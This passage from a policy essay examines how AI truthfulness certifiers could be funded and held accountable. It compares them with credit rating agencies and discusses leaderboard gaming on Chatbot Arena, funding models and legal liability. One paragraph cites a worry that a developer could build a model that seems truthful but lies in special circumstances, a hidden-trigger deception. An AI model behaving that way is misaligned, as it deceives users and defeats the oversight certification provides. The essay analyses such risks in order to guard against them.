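| 1,000 | 3% | 13% | below 0.1% |

Longer tests help because luck averages out, but requiring developers to publish all their results helps more for the money. The model passes 5 percent of the time with four published tests of 200 questions, but 13 percent of the time with four tests of 1,000 questions if the developer can hide the bad results. The rule would have to cover every test a developer starts, because otherwise the developer could cancel tests that were going badly.

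Strict limits take much longer tests to check. Evans and colleagues point out that if a system produces a negligent falsehood on one input in 1,000, measuring its error rate takes thousands of inputs. With a limit of 0.1 percent, a model that errs three times as often as allowed would still answer 200 questions without a mistake 55 percent of the time. People can't grade thousands of answers cheaply, so certifiers would have to leave at least some of the grading to software.

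### Answers without an agreed truth

Longer tests offer little protection against a generous certifier. Suppose the certifier will excuse up to one answer in every hundred as a matter of opinion when the client needs that to pass. The model from the example can then make six errors on the 200-question test and still pass, which raises its chance of passing from 28 to 61 percent. On the 1,000-question test its chance rises from 3 to 55 percent, so the extra questions lose most of their benefit.

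A certifier has more room to inflate ratings of truthfulness than the rating agencies had with credit risk. A bond eventually pays or defaults, and a default is not a matter of opinion. But economists who have read the same studies disagree about whether minimum wages reduce employment. Evans and colleagues suggest that on such questions an AI system should fail if it is overconfident and pass if it admits that others read the evidence differently.

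This rule is sensible for a developer to follow but hard for a paid certifier to apply, because the certifier has to judge whether the system hedged enough rather than check a fact. The certifier also has a reason to judge unevenly. Like the S&P analysts who searched a failing CDO model for mistakes, it would reread a failing client's wrong answers to see whether any might be defensible, but would have no reason to reread the right ones.

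If a certifier also judges negligence by comparing a system with similar ones, it will excuse any falsehood that they all repeat. Moody's made much the same excuse for missing the fall in house prices, which was that others had missed it too. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that evaluators could build their own AI system for comparison, though doing so for many subjects would be expensive. If certifiers use similar AI models to grade answers, they may all miss the same errors, and combining their results would not help.

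### A moving target

A certifier tests one version of a model, but the public may use another. *Truthful AI* found no general technical way for a user to confirm that a system running on a company's computers is the one that passed. It proposed occasional audits, with severe penalties for a company that switched systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want findings to lapse automatically once the conditions behind them no longer hold.

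Developers can also tune a model to the test. Evans and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, a developer might build a system that seems truthful but lies in special circumstances, which they compare to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Even without such a scheme, a developer that knows roughly what the certifier will ask can train the model on similar questions, which will raise its score more than its general truthfulness. Arrangers did something similar when they used the agencies' free software to design securities.

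### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of how developers behave when they can hide results comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. The scores measure which answers people like, and people may well like a false one. Developers still cite their rank when they launch a model, much as they would cite a certificate.

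*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from universities, and they suspect that only some developers knew private testing was possible.

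They also tried it themselves, entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

The operators rejected most of these conclusions. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they replied that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that the scores of the identical copies were within the normal margin of error. They also said that a simulation in which private testing greatly raised the best score depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. (Singh and colleagues give the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.) The operators estimated that choosing the best of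 50 tests adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes come in.

The operators are probably right about luck. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95 percent margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points too high on average. That is enough to pass several rivals but much less than 100 points, and new votes would correct the error.

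*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators' side, distinguishes this kind of luck from choosing a version that really is better, which it treats as part of what a benchmark is for. That is fair if the score measures what users need. But a developer with 27 versions may find the one that best suits the voters, and more votes from the same people will not show whether it is actually better. In April 2025 Arena said that Meta had tested a Llama 4 model customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard separately. A developer could similarly choose the version that does best on a certifier's questions, and that version might be no more truthful on anything else.

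Access to the test's questions may help too. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. When the researchers trained a small model partly on such data, it won 49.9 percent of comparisons on a related test called ArenaHard, up from 23.5 percent without the data. The site's operators object that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain on the real site might be smaller. But a certifier could realistically use a fixed set of questions graded by an AI system.

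Most of the researchers who did the study had a stake in the dispute. Several worked at Cohere, a developer whose models were on the leaderboard, and they began the study because they thought the site was showing one of those models too rarely. They disclosed this. The leaderboard's operators do not deny that private testing took place.

Arena, as the service is now called, has changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, a model that was tested privately keeps a preliminary score until enough people have voted on the public version. If a developer puts a model on the leaderboard before its general release and then releases something different, Arena removes it until it can test the model again. Once a test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

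Arena's new rules deal with lucky scores and switched models, but developers may still test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and hide those they don't like by withdrawing the versions. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time.

Arena also has more to lose from offending developers than it did in 2025. In September of that year, it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Annualized revenue from these sales reached $100 million by June 2026, up from $30 million in December 2025, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026). Arena earns more when customers order more evaluations, because they pay by usage. It has also raised $250 million from investors, including the venture capital firms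 Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins.

There is no evidence that Arena has sold a better rank, and because the public supplies the votes, a rank would be harder to change than a credit rating. Developers' payments are more likely to affect Arena's rules. Developers might order fewer evaluations if Arena had to publish all the results, so Arena has a commercial reason to leave private test results unpublished.

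### Tests that developers don't order

Outsiders could expose a certifier that was too generous, a risk that the rating agencies mostly escaped. Nobody could rate a mortgage security without the arranger's data, but anyone can question a public chatbot, and asking a few thousand questions costs little. Artificial Analysis, a company with just over 20 staff at the start of 2026, does this regularly and publishes the results whether or not the developer likes them.

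The original version of its factual knowledge test has 6,000 questions, on subjects from law to software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience* that a model gains one point for a correct answer, loses one for an incorrect answer, and gets nothing for saying it doesn't know. The model's net score is its total points as a percentage of the number of questions. The paper also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't answer correctly. The rest of those questions are ones it answered partially or said it couldn't answer.

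In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-5 was joint top for correct answers, with 39 percent, but its hallucination rate was 81 percent. It therefore got about 49 percent of all the questions wrong, for a net score of about -10. OpenAI is unlikely to have paid to publicise that score. Only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero.

Scores had improved a great deal by the start of November 2026, although the company had made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on net score, with 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers but came third on net score, with 46. The published figures imply very different habits when the two models are unsure:

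| | Correct | Wrong | Partial answer or "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 68% | about 22% | about 10% |

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. Three models could therefore each be called the best on the same test. A developer that could choose its certifier's measure would have another way to shop for a good result, even if every certifier asked the same questions.

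Artificial Analysis has several defences against tuning and switched models. It has released only a tenth of the questions. If developers had trained their models on those, the models should do better on them than on the secret ones. Across 86 models in October 2026, the average score was 0.2 points lower on the released questions. The secret questions aren't perfectly safe, because a developer that runs its own model receives every question a tester sends it. The company also runs tests from accounts that developers cannot identify, to check that they don't give it a special version of a model. Its founders call this a "mystery shopper" policy in an interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026).

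The founders paid for the first tests, then later raised money from AI Grant, a programme run by investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The company now sells research subscriptions to businesses and private testing to businesses and AI developers. The founders say that nobody pays to appear in the public rankings, and that developers accept the secret checks because they want to be sure their competitors can't cheat either.

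This arrangement is better than developer-pays certification, because a developer cannot stop a bad result by refusing to hire the company. There is still a potential conflict of interest, since some of the ranked developers may also be customers for private tests. Side business of this kind often goes with lenient inspection. The company has also relied on the developers' products. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote and filtered the original questions, and a Google model graded the answers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording might favour models related to GPT-5, though GPT-5's poor result suggests that any help it got was small. They chose the Google model because it agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives they tried.

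Public tests like this one would make it hard to inflate a certificate that covers a public model's answers to short factual questions. If a certifier passed a model that Artificial Analysis had found to be wrong on a fifth of its questions, buyers could ask for an explanation. But AA-Omniscience tests only brief answers, in English, from models that cannot search the web and are instructed to admit ignorance. It would not detect a chatbot that misleads a patient over a long conversation or slants its answers on a disputed subject. Outsiders also cannot question an AI agent that a bank or hospital uses only internally. Inflation seems most likely for these systems, because buyers would depend on the paid certificate as buyers of mortgage securities depended on the rating.

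## How could AI certifiers be paid without depending on the companies they judge?

Donors and developers supply most of the money for outside assessment of AI. In an appendix on alternatives, Brundage and colleagues list payment by insurers, a regulator's fund, businesses that use AI in risky or regulated work, an industry levy, or a mixture of these. They recommend none of them because there is little evidence on how well they work. But they think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, since both should care more about accuracy than about pleasing a client.

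Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed audits in other American industries, from organic food to nursing homes. They conclude that the audited company should ideally neither choose nor pay the auditor. But in all six schemes they surveyed where private firms carried out third-party audits, the audited company did both. A regulator chose the auditor only in the four schemes where the auditors were public bodies. A system that assigned private certifiers to AI developers would therefore have few American models to copy.

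### A levy on developers, with assigned certifiers

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading developer pay about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* would make payment compulsory. Certifiers would bid for each job by submitting a plan of their tests. A committee on which developers had no vote would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices. A developer could object that a certifier had a conflict of interest or lacked expertise, but it could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay as the certifier completed agreed stages of the work. It would pay no bonus for a pass or for finding more failures,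 since a bonus for failures would reward harshness instead of accuracy.

Even a small levy would raise a lot of money by the standards of this field. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, so a 0.1 percent levy on it would raise about $50 million a year.

| Source of money | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent of OpenAI's revenue | $50 million |
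| 0.05 percent of one leading developer's capital spending, as Koivula and Tlaie propose | $10 million to $50 million |
| Reported funding of Britain's AI Security Institute | £66 million (nearly $90 million) |

OpenAI alone could thus supply more than half of the British institute's budget, which covers much more than truthfulness. Suppose a certificate requires two specialists to judge each of 5,000 answers, at $25 per judgement. The grading would cost $250,000, and $50 million would pay for 200 certificates a year. Finding enough qualified people would be harder than finding the money.

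Developers that give their models away would find a levy on capital spending harder to avoid than one on revenue, because they may earn little from the models while spending heavily on computers.

Having developers pay a levy and assigning certifiers to them removes a developer's power to reward a lenient certifier, but only if the developer cannot withdraw. Koivula and Tlaie would start with voluntary money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a federal clearinghouse that would assign auditors but rely on an opt-in fee from developers. Developers with the most to hide would have the least reason to opt in, and any that joined could threaten to leave.

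Meta's Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against the company's content decisions, is partly protected from financial pressure from Meta. Meta put $130 million into a trust to support the board for six years and cannot take the money back. The board still needs Meta to top up the trust, so its funding is secure for only a few years at a time.

Assignment also makes certifiers dependent on the fund. It would be the main buyer of their work, and a certifier that displeased the fund's administrator might have no other customers. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that a separate body review a random selection of completed jobs, so that assignments depend on the quality of the work. The reviewer could check plain facts by asking the model the same questions again, much like the back-checks in Gujarat, but on disputed claims it would only be adding another opinion.

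Independent funding does not guarantee certifiers access to the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers would still decide who may examine their models and in what form. A levy law would therefore need to require access as well as payment. *Key Institutional Considerations* adds that a certifier may report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Under that rule, a developer cannot earn a pass by withholding records.

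### Insurers

An insurer that covers a company against claims over its AI could hire the certifier itself and recover the cost through the premium. Brundage and colleagues describe insurers as natural clients for auditors, because a lenient certificate would cost them money. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs two of the paper's many authors, stands to benefit from this argument, but the argument is sound, if limited.

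The difficulty is that an insurer cares about claims, and most falsehoods never lead to one. The following figures are invented, but they show how large the gap could be for a widely used chatbot:

| False answer | Times per year | Claims per year | Average claim | Annual cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose of a medicine | 2,000 | 10 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Wrong refund terms | 50,000 | 200 | $500 | $100,000 |
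| False statement about history or politics | 500,000 | none | none | nothing |

Nine out of ten of these falsehoods cost the insurer nothing. If it divided its testing budget according to what each kind costs it, it would spend ten dollars on doses for every dollar on refund terms, and nothing on history or politics. The resulting certificate would be a good guide to whether a system is likely to get its owner sued. It would not cover falsehoods about an election, because people misled by them usually have no claim to make, and many never learn they were misled.

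Insurers can also misjudge risks, even with their own money at stake, as AIG did with mortgage CDOs. If a thousand insured clinics use the same model, one wrong dose in its training could produce claims from all of them at once. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will offer lower premiums to developers that undergo credible assessment, but they acknowledge that such widespread risks make this difficult. An insurer may prefer to exclude AI from its policies, which would leave it no reason to pay for a test. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for such exclusions quickly.

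How much an insurer wants accuracy also depends on the rules it faces. American life insurers sought generous private ratings because these reduced the capital they had to hold. If regulators let insurers hold less capital against policies on certified AI systems, they would have a reason to want generous certificates too.

Having insurers pay for certification therefore looks promising for narrow uses, such as medical or legal advice, where errors cause measurable harm and the law lets victims claim compensation. But it is a poor way to fund a general certificate of truthfulness.

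### Business customers

Hospitals, banks and other businesses that buy AI systems could pay for certificates, much as investors can pay for credit ratings. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes sophisticated companies that already check their AI systems largely from scratch, without shared standards or independent verification. If 200 hospitals split the cost of a $250,000 certificate, each would pay $1,250 and probably get a better test than it could run itself.

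These customers suffer when a system is wrong, so a certifier they chose together would have little reason to please the developer. Factory audits offer some support for this, since auditors reported more violations when the buyer paid than when the supplier did. Customers could also ask for tests that match how they use the system, which would be very useful because a model that is reliable on general knowledge may be unreliable at summarizing patients' notes.

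However, this would bring back the old problem with investor-paid ratings. Each hospital would prefer the other 199 to pay, and latecomers would be hard to charge once the result was known. A group could limit this problem by buying the certificate through an existing trade association, or by making the developer's contract conditional on certification.

Customers may also lack the information a certifier needs. *Key Institutional Considerations* describes how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its own software and failed to give state auditors complete and timely records when they asked.

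A business customer also doesn't always want the truth. A shop may be content with a chatbot that exaggerates how good its products are. A hospital that has spent millions on a system would rather not learn that it must be replaced, just as an investor who owns a bond dislikes a downgrade. If a regulator required hospitals to use certified systems, the hospital would want its system to pass almost as much as the developer would.

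### Public evaluators

A government could employ the certifiers itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies* and found that public bodies tended to be more involved where the possible harm was severe and uncertain, the companies' claims were costly to check, and the information was sensitive, as in aviation. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments directly test advanced AI for critical risks, such as those to national security. They estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States could need hundreds of staff, and suggest funding them through a mix of public money and industry fees.

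They would leave standard question-and-answer benchmarks to private firms under public oversight. Many truthfulness tests work this way, since they only require asking questions and grading the replies. Their reasoning therefore supports a public body that supervises truthfulness certifiers more than one that certifies AI systems itself. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, took a similar position in 2024. Its *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* favours federal support for independent auditors, along with enough expertise inside government to act as a backstop.

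Evaluators on public salaries don't need to win clients, but they depend on politicians. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (November 2026) reported concern about a federal testing centre that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports. In its proposal for a clearinghouse, the Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. It proposes that agencies oversee private auditors instead of doing the audits themselves, although a president who controlled the clearinghouse could still influence which auditors got the work.

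A public evaluator may also have other duties that conflict with honest testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded laboratory, independent of commercial interests, to evaluate AI models. The same laboratory would help the government promote American exports and counter foreign competition. If it found that a leading American model was less truthful than a Chinese one, that finding could undermine this other work.

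### Philanthropy

Donors already support METR and several other evaluators. A certifier funded this way chooses what to test and isn't paid by the companies it judges. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support a whole industry of assessors. A certifier that must renew its grants every couple of years also has to keep its donors satisfied.

Some opponents already use donors' views to discredit evaluators. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to give where it does the most good and has funded much work on AI risk. Such ties do not show that a test is biased, and the critics may have their own interests. But a truthfulness certificate is useful only if people who disagree about politics accept it, so even unfair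 suspicion makes it less useful.

An endowment would protect a certifier from pressure by both donors and clients. If an endowment can safely spend 4 percent of its value each year, a certifier would need $1.25 billion to spend $50 million a year indefinitely. That sum is not unreasonable for this industry, since Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in outside evaluation. But an endowed certifier could become careless without losing income, so it would need outside checks on its work at least as much as one that depends on fees.

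### Developer payment under strict rules

The least disruptive option is to let developers keep paying but limit their influence over certifiers. Brundage and colleagues call for certifiers to disclose all financial ties, for standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for a cooling-off period when staff move between a developer and an auditor. The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result is a similar rule.

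Long contracts could go further. A certifier on a one-year contract risks losing all future fees from a client if it fails that client's model. If the contract instead lasted five years, the developer could not end it over a bad result, and neither side could renew it, the certifier would lose no fees from that client by being strict. But it would still want contracts from other developers, who would notice how strict it had been, so the pressure to be lenient would return whenever a developer chose a new certifier.

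Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, while the firm pays the bill. Under a similar rule, AI developers would still pay for certification but would no longer choose the certifier. Letting them choose is more dangerous than letting them pay. The rule would also be easier to set up than a new fund.

Long contracts can make certifiers too friendly with their clients. Regular rotation is the usual remedy, but Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence for it. In one study, changing the lead partner on a company's audit brought few benefits, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a change. A new auditor also has to learn how the company works. This should be less of a problem for truthfulness certifiers, because they can learn much of what they need by questioning the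 model from outside.

Cooling-off periods stop an evaluator from going easy on a future employer, but the field is small, and a two-year ban on moving between certifiers and AI companies would keep some of the best-qualified people out of it.

Requiring developers to publish audits is easier to justify. HireVue commissioned an audit of its software for screening job applicants. According to Raji and colleagues, the company controlled the audit's scope and publicity, and required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading the report. A rule that developers must publish every audit they begin would have prevented this.

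Official approval of certifiers cannot replace these rules. In the survey by Raji and colleagues, every third-party scheme that let the company choose its auditor also had a system for accrediting auditors. The big rating agencies had official status too, but they still competed for arrangers' business.

### Commercial pressure and political pressure

A government may care a great deal about which answers a truthfulness certifier counts as correct, for example on minimum wages, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with fire safety or pollution. A developer that pays for a certificate wants to pass, but it usually doesn't care which answer is correct. Commercial pressure therefore tends to make a certifier lenient about everything, while political pressure can make it strict about the wrong things.

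The second kind of error could do more damage. Lenient certification leaves buyers with a worse product than they expected, but if a certifier's list of correct answers is politically slanted, developers that need the certificate will train their models to give those answers to everyone who uses them. The danger is greatest when a single public body issues a compulsory certificate, because a developer that disagreed would have no other certifier to use.

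*Key Institutional Considerations* acknowledges that nobody has a good solution. Evaluators can disclose financial conflicts and withdraw from a case, but political and ideological bias is harder to detect, even for the person who has it.

It would help if certifiers tested only claims with an agreed way of checking them, such as whether a quotation is genuine, what a statute says, or what dose appears on a medicine's label. A politician would find it hard to dispute such answers without looking foolish. But this limit would exclude many of the subjects on which people most need protection from falsehoods. It would also give some power to whoever sets it, since an official could remove an embarrassing fact from the test by calling it disputed.

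Narrow certificates are also easy to oversell. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but apparently covered too little to change what employers did. A developer with a certificate for quotations and statutes would be tempted to advertise its model as "certified truthful". The certificate should prominently list the subjects the certifier did not test.

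Another partial answer is to have several certifiers funded from different sources, such as a levy, a government budget and an endowment. Suppose three of them must settle the correct answer to each test question, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of political capture.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Chance that captured certifiers can insert a false answer | Chance that they can block a true one |
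|---|---|---|
| One certifier decides alone | 10% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27% |
| Two of the three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring unanimity almost rules out an official falsehood but lets any one captured certifier veto an inconvenient fact. A majority rule handles both dangers better. The figures are optimistic, because a government that pressured its own institute would probably also pressure the levy's administrator. The arrangement works only if developers must accept the joint result and cannot pick the most lenient of the three certifiers.

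Funding a single certifier from both government and industry may also help. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies the harm done by air pollution. The two sponsors often want different answers. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, and both are independent of the sponsors. An AI certifier could copy this arrangement, but it would have less protection on questions where the government and the developers wanted the same answer.

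Published methods would let outsiders see whether a certifier had given in to either kind of pressure. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that evaluators record their plan before testing begins and justify any later change. For truthfulness, the record should include the accepted answers and the evidence for each, so that the certifier could not quietly change them to suit a client. The certifier would have to keep current questions secret, but it could release them once the certificate had expired. Historians, doctors and economists of differing politics could then check the old questions for slant, and the certifier would write new ones knowing that they would be checked too.

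## Could legal liability keep AI certifiers accurate?

A certifier that had to compensate people harmed by its careless certificates would have a reason to be strict, whoever paid its fee. De Bruyne considers the threat of lawsuits the best way to make credit ratings accurate, and thinks scholars should work out what form liability should take instead of debating whether rating agencies should face it. Before 2008, American law protected the agencies from most such suits.

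### Why rating agencies were hard to sue

An investor who lost money on a AAA security usually had no contract with the agency that rated it, and American courts are reluctant to let strangers sue over a careless statement. In a 1931 case about an accounting firm, Judge Benjamin Cardozo explained that one mistaken report could expose its author to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

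The agencies also argued that the First Amendment protects a rating as an opinion, much like a newspaper editorial. Courts often agreed if the agency had published the rating to everyone. The investor then had to prove that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Orange County, California, sued S&P for $2 billion after going bankrupt in 1994 and settled for $140,000.

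A benefit of this protection is that issuers cannot easily use lawsuits to silence agencies that criticise them. In 1999 a Colorado school district lost a suit against Moody's over an unsolicited negative comment the agency had published on its bonds.

Investors had a stronger claim against other experts. When a company sells securities to the public, accountants who consent to be named in the sale documents are liable for errors in the parts they prepared. Investors generally don't have to prove carelessness, and the accountants escape liability only by proving that they investigated reasonably. In 1982 the SEC exempted the NRSROs from this liability through Rule 436(g), so an arranger could print S&P's rating in its documents without making S&P liable for it.

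### The repeal of Rule 436(g)

Section 939G of the Dodd-Frank Act abolished the exemption when the act became law on 21 July 2010. The agencies refused to let issuers name them in sale documents. Ordinary companies could leave their ratings out with little trouble. But SEC rules required the documents for an asset-backed security to disclose any rating on which the sale depended, and the issuer now needed the agency's consent to do so. Without that consent, new public sales of these securities stalled.

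On 22 July 2010, SEC staff told Ford's lending arm in a letter that they would not recommend action against issuers that omitted the ratings. This relief was due to expire in January 2011, but in November 2010 the staff extended it indefinitely. The repeal is still law, but the agencies still avoid the liability it was meant to impose. Bradshaw (2020), who favours suing agencies for ordinary negligence, writes that Dodd-Frank's attempts to widen their liability were "almost immediately neutered".

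The repeal was in practical effect too briefly to show whether the agencies would have accepted liability for a higher fee. Accountants have accepted liability since 1933. Their work is easier to defend in court because they report on accounts that already exist, whereas a rating is a forecast. A truthfulness certificate would be more like an audit in this respect, since it records how a model did on a test the certifier has already run.

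### What the lawsuits achieved

Investors had more success suing over ratings that few people had seen. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank sued Morgan Stanley, Moody's and S&P over notes from a structured investment vehicle, a company that borrowed cheaply to buy longer-term securities, including mortgage-backed ones. In 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the fraud claims, holding that the usual First Amendment protection did not cover ratings sent only to a select group of investors. The defendants settled in 2013, shortly before trial.

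California's public employee pension fund, CalPERS, had bought $1.3 billion of similar notes. It sued for negligent misrepresentation, which does not require proof that the agency lied, and a California appeals court let the case proceed in 2014.

In Australia, a group of local councils led by Bathurst won a full judgment after losing most of the money they put into notes that ABN AMRO had created and S&P had rated AAA. The trial judge found in 2012 that no reasonably competent agency could have given that rating. S&P had taken a crucial figure for market volatility from ABN AMRO without checking it. De Bruyne describes the judgment as the first to accept that a rating agency can owe investors a duty of care without a contract.

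The largest payments went to governments. The US Justice Department sued S&P in 2013 for falsely claiming that its ratings were objective. S&P replied that such claims were "puffery", too vague for investors to rely on, but the judge rejected this argument. S&P settled without admitting that it had broken the law, but it acknowledged that its decisions about updating its CDO model had depended partly on how an update would affect its business with issuers. Moody's acknowledged using a more lenient standard for some securities than the one it had published.

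| Case | Outcome | What the agencies paid |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank | Settled in 2013 | Not announced |
| CalPERS | Settled with S&P in 2015 and Moody's in 2016 | S&P $125 million, Moody's $130 million |
| Bathurst and other councils | S&P lost in 2012 and again on appeal in 2014 | Damages, shared with two other firms |
| US government and states against S&P | Settled in 2015 | $1.375 billion |
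| US government and states against Moody's | Settled in 2017 | $864 million |

These large sums probably would not have deterred anyone in 2006. Suppose an S&P manager had known that year that the firm would pay $1.375 billion in 2015, and had treated each year's money as worth 10% less than the previous year's. The payment would have seemed worth about $530 million, less than S&P earned from structured finance in 2007 alone. A manager who saw only a one in four chance of having to pay would have put the cost at about $130 million.

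### Europe's civil liability rule

In 2013 the European Union added article 35a to its regulation on rating agencies, giving investors and issuers a right to sue the agencies directly. An agency must pay damages if it breaks one of the regulation's listed rules intentionally or with gross negligence, and the breach affects a rating. An investor must also have relied on the rating reasonably and with due care.

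Investors have made very little use of this right. The listed rules mostly concern procedures, such as managing conflicts of interest, so an agency that carefully follows a bad model has not broken them. The European Commission wanted agencies to prove their innocence once an investor had made a plausible case, but the final law leaves the burden of proof on the investor, who cannot see the agency's files. National courts decide what counts as gross negligence, so the standard can differ between countries.

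### Breast implants certified by TÜV Rheinland

People injured by a certified product can sue its certifier, and a physical injury is easier to prove than a bad investment decision. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women and filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP had chosen and paid a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, which approved PIP's quality system. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV.

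TÜV said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the industrial silicone when inspectors were due. The women replied that purchase records would have revealed the fraud, because PIP had not bought enough approved silicone for the implants it was making.

Courts disagreed for years over TÜV's liability. A French commercial court held it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court set the reversal aside in 2018. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2020 that patients could in principle claim damages from a careless certifier. In May 2021 the Paris appeal court found that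 TÜV had been negligent, but left many of the women's individual awards to be decided later.

It took 11 years to get that far, even though the victims were identifiable and the implants could be cut open and tested. The scandal changed inspection faster than the lawsuits did. A 2017 law requires European certifiers to make unannounced visits to medical device makers at least once every five years.

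### How much liability is enough?

Liability deters leniency if a certifier can expect to pay more in damages than it gains by being lenient. Suppose that passing a bad system wins a certifier $1 million in later business, and that the system does $100 million of harm. Suppose also that a careful certifier passes 1 percent of bad systems and a lenient one passes 10 percent, and that victims who are legally entitled to damages win them in one case out of five.

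| Rule | Careful certifier expects to pay | Lenient certifier expects to pay | Is it worth being lenient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability (pays for any bad system it passed) | $200,000 | $2 million | No |
| Negligence (pays only if it was careless) | nothing | $2 million | No |
| Gross negligence, which victims prove in one case out of twenty | nothing | $500,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, with damages capped at $10 million | nothing | $200,000 | Yes |

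Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but even a careful certifier has to add $200,000 to the price of every certificate. A leading developer might be able to afford that, but it might be prohibitive for a start-up. Bradshaw suggests that investors could already try to hold rating agencies strictly liable by treating a rating as a defective product. The analogy is weak for a certificate that openly allows some errors.

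Negligence looks ideal in the table because it assumes that courts never make mistakes. A judge who knows that a system went on to harm people may find it hard to believe that a careful certifier could have passed it. If courts wrongly blamed careful certifiers half the time, each certificate would cost a careful firm an expected $100,000. Some firms would refuse to certify difficult systems, and others would fail anything borderline, much as corporate bond ratings became harsher but less informative after Dodd-Frank.

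A cap on damages makes the risk easier to insure, and Germany caps what a company's auditor owes for ordinary negligence. But a cap low enough to reassure certifiers may be too low to deter carelessness. A certifier's limited funds also weaken deterrence, because a firm with $10 million cannot pay a $100 million judgment. METR is unusually well funded for an AI evaluator, yet the $71 million in new commitments it reported over six months would not have covered a judgment of that size.

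Compulsory insurance would let victims collect from small certifiers. It would also deter leniency if insurers charged lenient certifiers more, which they could do only by checking the certifiers' work. Which victims could collect would depend on the policy's terms. French law required PIP to carry insurance, but its policy covered only women treated in France, and PIP exported most of its implants. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU's ban on discrimination by nationality did not prohibit this limit.

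The best combination for AI certifiers is probably liability for ordinary negligence, compulsory insurance and a cap on damages that rises with the number of people who use the system. Lawmakers would also have to define careful work in advance, for instance by setting a minimum number of test questions, so that certifiers did not have to guess what a court would expect.

### Who could show a loss from a false certificate?

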